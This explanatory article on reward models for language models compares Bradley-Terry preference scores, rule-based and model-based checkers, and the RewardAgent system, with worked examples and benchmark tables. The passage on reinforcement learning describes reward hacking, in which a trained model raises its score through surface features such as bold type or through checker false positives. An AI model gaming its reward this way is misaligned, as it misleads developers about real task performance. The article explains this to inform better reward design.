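# Combining preference reward models with automatic checks of factuality and instruction following

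## What preference models and automatic checks each measure

A reward is a number that rates an answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use rewards to pick the best of several answers and to train the model to produce more answers like the good ones. Both uses involve far more answers than people could rate by hand, so a program has to compute the rewards.

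A preference reward model is trained on comparisons of answers, and its score estimates how much people would like a given answer. A checker tests a single aspect of correctness, such as whether an essay stays under 500 words or whether a maths answer equals the known solution. An answer can do well on one and badly on the other, so several research groups have combined the two into a single reward. Whether that reward is more reliable than a preference score alone depends on what each part measures and how each part goes wrong.

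### Learning a score from comparisons

A lot of later work follows the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer (36 pairs for nine answers). OpenAI then removed a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and an answer.

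The training uses a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

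loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to about 0.18 and the loss would rise to about 1.70. The correction to the model would be about four and a half times as strong, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

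Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding ten to every score does not change its result. A developer therefore cannot tell from a score of 3 alone whether an answer is correct, or even whether it is good.

The comparisons are noisy. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the preference model can learn only a general tendency. A ranking also combines all aspects of an answer's quality into one judgment. When OpenAI evaluated its finished models, it asked labelers to mark separately whether an answer made things up and whether it met the constraints in the prompt, but the loss above depends only on which answer ranked higher.

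A developer can also skip this training and prompt an existing language model to act as a judge. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. It contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail while ignoring the answers' length and order. The judge must write a short explanation, then give a verdict of A, B or a tie. These instructions do not guarantee an unbiased verdict. Lambert notes that GPT-4, a common judge, has a known length bias and favors text that resembles its own.

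### When the better-liked answer is wrong

This invented example shows how much the answer people like can differ from the correct one. A user asks who first reached the South Pole and when, in at most 30 words. The first answer is: "Roald Amundsen led the first party to reach the South Pole, on 14 December 1911." The second is: "Great question! The remarkable Norwegian explorer **Roald Amundsen** reached the South Pole first, arriving with four companions and their sled dogs on 14 December 1912, some five weeks ahead of Robert Falcon Scott's ill-fated British expedition."

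The second answer is warmer and more detailed, but it is 36 words long and gives the wrong year. A preference reward model might well score it 2.0 and the first answer 0.5, which corresponds to a prediction that 82% of people would choose the second. That prediction could be accurate, because few people count words or look up a date that sounds right. The model would then be doing what it was trained to do, but the wrong answer would still get the higher reward.

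Preference models also make their own mistakes by treating surface features as signs of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as features that can sway a score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bulleted lists, jargon, flattery and broad statements with little concrete detail. According to that paper, the likely cause is the training data. If lists appear more often in the answers that annotators preferred, a model can learn to reward lists.

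Length is the best-documented case. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to 477 words on average. An older model did no better than chance at telling the concise correct answers from the incorrect ones, yet it reliably scored the padded correct answers above the incorrect ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. The study also found that when a correct answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in picking it dropped by 22.6% on average.

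*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers partly deserve their higher scores because they often contain more information. It cites a finding that, in an uncorrected reward model, the link between length and score flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A uniform penalty on long answers would therefore discard some real information along with the bias.

Style can also outweigh substance in a preference model's judgments. RM-Bench is a reward benchmark, a set of prompts with better and worse answers. In its hard setting, the better answer is always the plainer of the two, as *BiasReducer* (2026) explains. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a preference model called ArmoRM on the chat portion. It picked the better answer 76.7% of the time in the normal setting and 34.6% in the hard one, compared with 50% for random guessing.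 The benchmark's designers built the hard pairs to set style against quality, so the 34.6% result doesn't show how often ArmoRM fails in ordinary use.

### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checkers are short programs that test the form of an answer. They apply to hard constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword, which a program can test objectively. Soft constraints concern meaning or style, such as a friendly tone, and need judgement.

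Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the standard test of this kind, IFEval. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of hard constraint, each checked by a short Python function that returns true or false. Some types set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require a keyword a certain number of times, forbid commas, or require the whole output to be in JSON, a structured data format. To write the prompts, the team added one to three randomly selected constraints to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited each prompt by hand. Models are scored on the share of individual constraints they meet and, more strictly, on the share of prompts in which they meet every constraint.

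A program of this kind measures only form. In the South Pole example, a word counter would reject the second answer at 36 words, but it would accept a 30-word answer that named the wrong explorer. Such a program also cannot test soft constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes FollowBench, another test of instruction following, which covers style and situation as well as format and relies on strong language models as evaluators.

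Claim checking tests whether the facts in an answer are correct. The checker, usually a language model with tools, picks out the factual claims, writes search queries, gathers evidence and compares each claim with what it finds. For the second South Pole answer, it would extract the date, retrieve a source that gives 1911, and mark the claim as false. Peng and colleagues note that checking every claim separately takes many searches, so their system, RewardAgent, checks only the claims on which two answers differ. The evidence can come from a search engine or from what the language model learned in training. Both can mislead, since searches return irrelevant pages and a model's memory contains errors.

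When the correct answer is known, a checker can compare a response against it. For mathematics, the checker extracts the final answer, converts it into a symbolic expression, simplifies it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. A good checker accepts 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer.

All of these checkers produce both false positives, which are incorrect answers they accept, and false negatives, which are correct answers they reject. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a false negative. A prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes the sentence in bold. A strict text match fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. IFEval therefore has a second, loose score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program strips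 the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. But the loose score creates false positives, because an answer over a word limit can pass once the program has deleted its first line.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured both errors on 750 answers to 250 maths problems. They compared matching programs with a language model trained to verify answers and with AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics. They counted an answer as correct under the reward model if its score was at or above a threshold.

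| Procedure | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Accepted answers that were correct (precision) | Incorrect answers accepted (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward, a strict matching program | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, a more flexible matching program (verl version) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier, a language model | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
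| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The matching programs almost never accepted an incorrect answer, but the strict one rejected nine correct answers in ten. At the low threshold, the reward model accepted most correct answers but also nearly half of the incorrect ones. At the high threshold, it still accepted almost one incorrect answer in five. Tao and colleagues used a benchmark of problems that are hard to verify, many with awkward answer formats, so the matching programs should miss fewer correct answers on ordinary problems. Even so, the opposite weaknesses of the matching programs and the reward model are the best argument for combining them.

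### How developers use a reward

The least invasive use of a reward system is best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged. The model produces n answers to a prompt, the reward system scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Errors in the reward still matter, because a larger n gives more chances for a bad answer to get an undeserved high score and be selected.

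Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A reward system can supply these pairs by scoring several answers and marking a higher-scoring one as chosen. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model. In place of a reward score, it uses a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model at the start of training. Training widens the gap in this value between the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reinforcement learning loop.

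In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly writes new answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. This encourages reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured reward without doing better at the intended task. If a preference model overrates bold type, the model being trained can raise its reward by using more of it. With an automatic checker, the main risk is false positives, because an incorrect answer that passes receives the same reward as a correct one.

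Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from a checker instead of a preference model. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the name, explains that the checker can compare an answer with a single correct one, run tests on code, or check a format constraint. The model tries the same problems repeatedly, and each update makes answers that passed more likely.

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which sets the direction and size of its update:

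advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one of four answers passes the checker, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so training makes the passing answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from this reward on that prompt, however much the answers differ in quality. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

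A preference score could break such ties, because it rarely gives two answers exactly the same number. But this is risky because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four failing answers with rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce practically the same advantages as the group with one real success. A preference difference of 0.01, perhaps due only to bold type, would therefore affect the model's training as strongly as a correct answer does.

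## How RewardAgent adds checks to a preference score

RewardAgent simply adds the results of up to two checkers, one for facts and one for hard constraints, to a preference score from an existing reward model. Both checkers work by prompting ordinary language models. Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University released RewardAgent in February 2025 and presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna.

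The general formula for the reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y), summed over the checkers i in A(x).

Here r_RM(x, y) is the preference score and λ is its weight. A(x) is the set of checkers that the system picks for this prompt, a_i(x, y) is the result of checker i, and w_i is that checker's weight. Peng and colleagues set λ and every w_i to 1.0. When both checkers run, the reward is therefore

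reward = preference score + factuality score + constraint score.

A component called the router picks the checkers, and another called the judger adds their scores to the preference score, which always comes from ArmoRM. Peng and colleagues built two versions of everything else. One uses only GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The other uses Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, except for the constraint check, which uses Qwen2.5-Coder 7B because it needs a model that writes good code.

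Adding a second constraint to the South Pole question can show how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks who led the first party to reach the South Pole and when it arrived, in at most 30 words and including the word "Norwegian". One answer is "Roald Amundsen led the first party to reach the South Pole, on 14 December 1911." The other is "The remarkable Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole first, arriving with four companions and their sled dogs on 14 December 1912." The 1911 answer is correct and within the word limit, but it leaves out "Norwegian". The 1912 answer meets both constraints, using 23 words and including "Norwegian", but it gives the wrong year.

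### The preference score

Most preference reward models convert an answer directly into a single score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which first predicts 19 separate ratings and then combines them. ArmoRM adds one layer to an existing preference reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The existing model stayed fixed while the new layer was fitted to ratings of helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and other qualities in eight datasets.

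Most of the ratings turned out to rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating, and they choose the multiple so that what remains has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small network called the gating layer then reads the prompt and assigns each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. With g_j(x) for the weight of rating j and c_j for its verbosity correction, the score is

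r_RM(x, y) = Σ g_j(x) · (rating_j − c_j · verbosity).

The weights depend on the prompt because different qualities matter for different prompts. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and much less when it is a maths problem.

ArmoRM estimates all of these ratings from the text alone, including those that seem to overlap with RewardAgent's checks. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the page from which developers download ArmoRM, lists truthfulness, honesty, correctness and instruction following among the ratings. ArmoRM can't look up a date or run a word counter to check them. The ratings' names are also only a rough guide to what determines the score. In the page's demonstration, which asks for synonyms of "beautiful", code complexity has the largest weight.

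For the South Pole answers, suppose ArmoRM gives the 1911 answer 0.10 and the 1912 answer 0.14. These scores are invented but realistic in size. The 1912 answer, which is warmer but has the wrong year, scores slightly higher.

### The router

The router is a single prompt to the language model, containing the user's instruction and a short description of each check. According to these descriptions, an instruction needs the constraint check if it sets any extra requirement on the output, such as length, keywords, format or order. It needs the factuality check if an answer "potentially contains claims about factual information or world knowledge". The model replies with a code letter for each check that applies. For the South Pole question, it should return both letters. If it returned neither, the reward would be the ArmoRM score alone.

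Peng and colleagues say that choosing checks this way saves computation and keeps errors from unnecessary checks out of the reward. For example, a factuality score for a poem may be little more than noise.

The router's prompt contains the instruction but none of the answers, so all answers to an instruction go through the same checks and their rewards are sums of the same terms. The drawback is that the router can't choose checks to suit a particular answer. A request for a birthday greeting probably doesn't need a fact check, but an answer might add that the recipient shares a birthday with Mozart. If the router has left out the factuality check, nothing will test that claim.

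A mistake by the router can also change which answer wins. If the router skipped the factuality check, the 1912 answer would win the South Pole comparison, because it has the higher preference score and meets both constraints. Peng and colleagues found that RewardAgent did better on reward benchmarks when they picked the suitable check for each benchmark by hand, so the router's choices do lower the system's accuracy somewhat.

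### Checking only what two answers disagree about

To check factuality, the language model first reads two answers together and lists the most significant contradictions between their claims. For the South Pole answers, the list should include the year. The model then uses the list and the user's instruction to write one search query for each contradiction, perhaps "date Amundsen reached South Pole".

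Next, the system gathers evidence. By default, the language model answers the query from what it learned in training. Peng and colleagues also tested a version that sends the query to Google through a paid service called Serper. Finally, the model reads the evidence alongside both answers and scores each one for factual accuracy from 1 to 10. It might give the 1911 answer a 9 and the 1912 answer, which gets only the year wrong, a 5.

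Peng and colleagues compare this check with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore splits an answer into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information, and verifies every one. For two long answers with 15 such facts each, it has to verify 30 facts. If the answers contradict each other on only one point, RewardAgent needs one query. The difference is largest when the answers mostly agree, which is common when one model has written both. Peng and colleagues argue on these grounds that their check is more efficient, but they don't report how many searches or how much time it saved.

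The amount of work saved also depends on how many answers a developer wants to compare. FActScore rates each answer independently, so its work grows in proportion to the number of answers. RewardAgent's check must be repeated for each pair, and eight answers form 28 pairs. RewardAgent may still require less work, because FActScore would have to verify 120 facts if each of the eight answers contained 15, but the advantage is much smaller than for a single pair.

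Checking only contradictions also makes the check less accurate. If both answers gave 1912, the model would find no contradiction and miss the shared error. This wouldn't affect the choice between them, since both have the wrong year, but it matters when the developer wants to know whether the winning answer is true. Claims that only one answer makes are a bigger problem. The 1912 answer mentions four companions and the 1911 answer doesn't, which is a difference but not a contradiction. Amundsen did have four companions at the pole, but if the answer had said ten, the first step could easily have skipped the claim. An answer that adds false details to an otherwise correct account may therefore not be penalized.

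The general formula writes a checker's result as a_i(x, y), which depends on the prompt and one answer. The factuality score also depends on the other answer in the pair, y′, so a_fact(x, y, y′) would be more accurate. For example, the 1912 answer might get a 5 next to the 1911 answer but an 8 next to one that names Scott as the first to arrive, and its total reward would change accordingly. This causes no trouble with only two answers, but a developer who wants to rank many answers has to decide which ones to pair up.

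### Writing a test for each constraint

In the constraint check, the language model first reads the instruction and lists tests for the user's requirements, each with a short description, such as "NumberOfWordsChecker: 300+ word". Peng and colleagues tell the model to list only explicit constraints, give each test one constraint, and ignore the quality of the answer. The South Pole question should produce two tests, one for the 30-word limit and one for the word "Norwegian".

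For each item on the list, the model then writes a Python function that takes an answer and returns true or false. The function for the word limit could be as short as this:

```python
def check_following(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 30
```

IFEval's Python functions cover only a fixed list of constraint types. RewardAgent writes new functions for each prompt, so it can check constraints that nobody planned for, such as a ban on words ending in "-ly", but nobody inspects this code before it affects a reward.

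RewardAgent runs each function to catch some of the resulting errors. If Python reports an error, RewardAgent sends the code and the error message back to the model, which writes a corrected version. This can fix code that crashes, but not code that runs and tests the wrong thing. For example, if the model had written < instead of <= in the function above, Python would report no error, and the check would reject every answer of exactly 30 words.

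Soft constraints can cause a similar problem. Peng and colleagues intend the check for hard constraints only, but the instructions for the first step exclude only implied requirements of style. If a user explicitly asks for a friendly tone, that constraint could therefore get onto the list. The model would then have to write a Python function to check it, which might search for exclamation marks or the word "happy". Such a function would reward the kind of surface feature that already misleads preference models.

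Each function returns 1 if the answer meets its constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and the constraint score is the average. The 1911 answer meets the word limit but lacks the keyword, so it gets 0.5. The 1912 answer gets 1. Averaging gives partial credit, unlike IFEval's all-or-nothing score for each prompt. But each constraint counts for less when a prompt has more of them. Breaking one lowers the score by 0.5 when there are two and by 0.2 when there are five, even if the user cares about each one just as much.

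The constraint check takes less computation to repeat than the factuality check. Its functions depend only on the instruction, so a developer can generate them once and run them on every answer to that instruction.

### From three scores to one reward

The judger then adds the three scores, but the paper gives two different ranges for the factuality score. The main text describes it as "an integer score from 0 to 1", so it can only be 0 or 1, while the prompt in the appendix specifies a score between 1 and 10. The paper doesn't explain how one is converted to the other. Anyone rebuilding RewardAgent from the paper alone has to guess, although the code that Peng and colleagues released should show how the score is scaled.

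There are three obvious ways to handle the scores of 9 and 5 for the South Pole answers. The program could convert them to 1 for the more accurate answer and 0 for the other, divide both by 10, or add them as they are. All three keep every weight at 1.0. Each sum in the table lists the preference score, then the factuality score, then the constraint score.

| Treatment of the factuality score | 1911 answer (correct year) | 1912 answer (wrong year) | Higher reward |
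|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to 1 or 0 | 0.10 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.60 | 0.14 + 0 + 1 = 1.14 | 1911 answer |
| Divide by 10 | 0.10 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.50 | 0.14 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.64 | 1912 answer |
| Leave unchanged | 0.10 + 9 + 0.5 = 9.60 | 0.14 + 5 + 1 = 6.14 | 1911 answer |

In the second row, dividing the scores by 10 reverses the outcome, because it shrinks the factual difference between the answers to 0.4, less than the 0.5 that the 1911 answer loses by leaving out one word. With the scores unchanged, the factual difference is 4, which broken constraints could never outweigh because the constraint scores can differ by at most 1. How heavily RewardAgent penalizes a false date therefore depends on a conversion that the paper does not give.

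### Equal weights, unequal influence

The preference score also has a scale problem. Only the differences between two answers' scores affect which one is chosen, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A score that varies little between answers therefore has little influence on the sum, even if it has the same weight as the others.

ArmoRM's scores seem to be close together in practice, so they may not be comparable to a check that returns 0 or 1, even though a comment in the sample code on its download page gives their range as 0 to 1. For example, the documentation page *RewardModelScore*, by the software company Argilla, shows ArmoRM's scores for two correct answers to "How much is 2+2?". "The output of 2+2 is 4" gets 0.117 and "4" gets 0.103, a difference of 0.014.

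That example covers only two answers to one easy question, but a larger measurement supports the same conclusion. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined how two preference reward models arrive at their scores on about 695 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. The models were ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward series, also built on Llama. The table gives the average size of the gap between the two answers in a pair.

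| What the pairs test | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 9.4 |
| Correctness | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 5.2 |

The ArmoRM column only roughly approximates the scores that RewardAgent uses, because Nadaf's software by default takes the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 ratings, without the prompt-dependent weights or the correction for verbosity. Still, the figures are about the same size as the gap in Argilla's example, and only a very large correction would bring them near 1.

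ArmoRM's average gap on helpfulness, 0.08, is small compared with the differences the checkers produce. On a prompt with two constraints, breaking one lowers the score by 0.5, about six times as much. A prompt would need at least 13 constraints for breaking one to lower the score by less than that gap (1/13, or about 0.077). So with ArmoRM and weights of 1.0, RewardAgent comes close to ranking answers by their checks and using the preference score to break ties.

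Such ties may be fairly common, because the checks produce only a few different values. Suppose the factuality score is either 1 or 0. An answer that has its facts right but breaks both constraints gets 1 point from the checks, and so does an answer that has a fact wrong but meets both constraints. Their ArmoRM scores then determine which one ranks higher, even if those scores differ by only 0.01.

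ArmoRM's small gaps don't mean that it is unsure. When Wang and colleagues trained the gating layer, they used the Bradley-Terry loss but first multiplied the difference between two scores by a scaling factor β:

loss = −log σ(β · (r_RM(chosen) − r_RM(rejected))).

β started at 100 and was adjusted during training. At that starting value, the gap of 0.04 between the South Pole answers becomes 4, which corresponds to a 98% probability that people prefer the 1912 answer. RewardAgent's formula adds the raw scores without β, so a preference that could be strong contributes a difference of only 0.04 to the sum.

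A developer could give the preference score more influence by raising λ. With the factuality score converted to 1 or 0, the 1911 answer leads by 0.5 on the checks and trails by 0.04 · λ on preference, so its overall lead is

0.5 − 0.04 · λ.

At λ = 1 the lead is 0.46. It falls to 0.10 at λ = 10 and disappears at λ = 12.5. At λ = 100, the same as β's starting value, the 1912 answer wins by 3.5. The checkers almost entirely determine the result here when λ is 1.0, though that value may look neutral.

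With a different preference model, the same formula and weights could let the preference score outweigh the checks. Peng and colleagues note that RewardAgent can use any reward model in place of ArmoRM. With the Skywork model, the average gap in preference score on correctness pairs would be 4.5 points, while the two checks, which each run from 0 to 1, can together favor an answer by at most 2. If the Skywork model scored an answer that failed both checks completely higher by that average margin, that answer would beat one that had the right facts and met every constraint.

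One remedy is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them, for instance by dividing each by its typical spread among answers to the same prompt. Equal weights would then give the scores roughly equal influence, and developers could choose the balance deliberately. A developer who cares most about correctness, for example, might want the preference score only to break ties. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other weights may suit other uses. They also suggest that a network could set the weights for each prompt, much as ArmoRM's gating layer does for its ratings, but they leave this to future work.

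Adding the scores also makes rewards hard to compare between prompts. If each check is scored from 0 to 1, an answer can earn up to 2 points from the checks when the router selects both, and none when it selects neither. A perfect reply to a request for a poem might get a reward of 0.15, while a South Pole answer with the wrong year gets 1.14. This does no harm when a developer compares answers to the same prompt, or trains with GRPO, which subtracts the group average. But if a developer kept only training examples with a reward above 1, they would discard nearly all the poems and keep the South Pole answer with the wrong year.

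## Does the combined reward do better on reward benchmarks?

On the three reward benchmarks that Peng and colleagues chose, RewardAgent picked the better answer far more often than ArmoRM, the preference model inside it. The version built on GPT-4o mini scored 72.5% overall, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM. Most of that gain came from the two checks. The evidence from broader benchmarks is less favorable. A newer preference model of about ArmoRM's size does well on them without any checks, and in one later test RewardAgent did worse than a plain language-model judge.

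### The three test sets

Peng and colleagues used the chat portion of RM-Bench and the knowledge portion of JudgeBench, the parts of these existing benchmarks that involve factual correctness. RM-Bench presents each answer in three styles, so one correct and one incorrect answer make nine comparisons. In the normal setting both answers have the same style, while in the hard setting the correct one is plainer. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

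They built the third set, Tsinghua IFBench, because they knew of no benchmark that tested whether a reward system prefers answers that obey constraints. (Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has an unrelated test also called IFBench.) They started with 500 short requests from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed constraints on content, style, length, keywords and format, selected three to five for each request, and worked them into its wording. For example, a request to explain vaccines might become a request for a friendly explanation in under 100 words that includes a numbered list and the word "immune". GPT-4o then removed the instructions that contradicted themselves, leaving 444.

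GPT-4o also wrote eight answers to each instruction. Peng and colleagues paired an answer that met every constraint with one that didn't, and sorted the pairs by how many constraints the worse answer broke. It broke three or more in the 47 simple pairs, two in the 133 normal pairs, and one in the 264 hard pairs. Since the same model wrote both answers, they should be about equally fluent and differ mainly in the broken constraints. Some of the labels may be wrong, because an automatic procedure decided which answers met all the constraints, and no program can settle, for example, whether an answer is friendly enough.

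### How the scores compare

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each system preferred the better answer. GPT-4o mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acted as judges without extra checks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B had the highest overall score of the ordinary preference models.

| Reward system | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | Tsinghua IFBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
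| ArmoRM | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 82.7 | 35.1 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent, Llama version | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini version | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

The largest gain was on the hard RM-Bench pairs. ArmoRM chose the better answer in 34.6% of them and GPT-4o mini in 15.0%, while RewardAgent, which uses both, reached 60.2%. GPT-4o mini evidently does much better when it has to find a contradiction and gather evidence on it than when it just picks the better answer.

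RewardAgent's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is small and depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. The published overall scores match an average of the four columns, which counts RM-Bench twice. If each benchmark counts once, the lead falls from 3.4 points to about 2.5. On JudgeBench, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by 6.2 points, so the stronger model did better on knowledge questions even without the checks.

On Tsinghua IFBench, nearly all of the improvement over ArmoRM came from the hard pairs, where RewardAgent got 206 of 264 right and ArmoRM got 157. RewardAgent got 37 of the 47 simple pairs right, three more than ArmoRM, and it got four more of the normal pairs right. This may be because an answer that breaks several constraints often looks worse in other ways too, which a preference model can detect. An answer that breaks only one may otherwise look as good as the correct answer, so an automatic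 check such as a word counter helps more.

The Llama version also beat every ordinary preference model in the comparison, including one with 70 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues note that it beat its own language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, as well, but this means little because that model, used as a judge, scored only 11.3% overall and 2.6% on JudgeBench. Scores so far below guessing suggest that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

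### Which part produces the gain

RewardAgent might have done better only because it adds a second model's judgment. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing one or both checkers with a single step in which the language model scores the answer directly. They kept ArmoRM's score in the sum. They also tried perfect routing, where they chose the suitable check for each benchmark themselves, using factuality for RM-Bench and JudgeBench and constraints for Tsinghua IFBench.

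| Version and change | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Tsinghua IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, both checkers | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain score for facts | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain score for constraints | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain scores for both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, perfect routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama, both checkers | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
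| Llama, plain score for constraints | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama, plain scores for both | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama, perfect routing | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

The GPT-4o mini version lost 17.7 points on RM-Bench, 9.4 on JudgeBench and 16.7 on Tsinghua IFBench when the model's plain scores replaced both checkers. Compared with ArmoRM alone, which scored 55.7, 51.9 and 62.9, adding these plain scores made no real difference on RM-Bench, helped by about 7 points on JudgeBench and did harm on Tsinghua IFBench. So the gain depends on looking for contradictions and running code, which a second opinion can't replace.

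The two middle rows for GPT-4o mini show that each checker helps mainly on its own subject. Removing the factuality check lowered the RM-Bench score by 19.1 points and the Tsinghua IFBench score by only 1.9. Removing the constraint check lowered the Tsinghua IFBench score by 15.1 points and slightly raised the RM-Bench score.

The Llama version is less convincing on JudgeBench. With both checkers it scored 52.9, lower than the 55.5 it reached with plain scores. Perfect routing, which always chooses the right check, alone raised the score by 20.2 points to 73.1. Replacing the constraint check with a plain score raised it from 52.9 to 57.5, so unneeded constraint checks may explain part of the gap. Missing factuality checks probably explain much of the rest, but Peng and colleagues don't report how often the router chose each check.

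With perfect routing, the Llama version beat the GPT-4o mini version by about 3 points on each of the two factual benchmarks. This is hard to explain, because Llama 3 8B is the weaker model and has to supply the evidence from its own memory. Until another team repeats the test, the score of 73.1 is better evidence that routing matters than that an 8-billion-parameter model is a good fact checker.

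Perfect routing also isn't possible in ordinary use, because it requires knowing which benchmark a prompt came from. But a developer whose application has a single purpose can come close. For example, a system that only answers factual questions could run the factuality check every time, without a router.

### Why web search did not help

When Peng and colleagues switched the factuality check from the model's own memory to Google search, the overall score fell from 72.5 to 70.3 for the GPT-4o mini version and from 63.2 to 62.5 for the Llama version. They suggest that irrelevant or misleading text in the search results caused the drop.

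On JudgeBench, search lowered the GPT-4o mini version's score from 68.2 to 60.7 but raised the Llama version's from 52.9 to 55.2, perhaps because Llama 3 8B remembers fewer facts and so gains more from looking them up. The Llama version's overall score dropped with search, but by too little to mean much. Weighting each benchmark equally, its average rises by about 0.3 points.

Random variation also makes small differences between systems on the Tsinghua IFBench subsets unreliable. Web search changes only the factuality check, which has little to do with most of the benchmark's constraints. Yet with search, the GPT-4o mini version got 32 of the 47 simple pairs right, down from 37, and 107 of the 133 normal pairs, up from 92. Both shifts are about 11 percentage points.

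### What the comparison leaves out

The three test sets suit RewardAgent unusually well. Two depend on facts and the third on constraints, and RewardAgent has a checker for each kind. Its developers built the third set around the kinds of requirement its constraint checker tests. A fuller test would include requests for advice, stories or difficult conversations, where there may be nothing to check and a mistaken check can only do harm.

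The experiments also don't test the checkers alone, because every version of RewardAgent includes ArmoRM's score. Peng and colleagues could have tested them by setting λ to 0 and counting each tie as half a point. With equal weights, ArmoRM may do little more than break ties.

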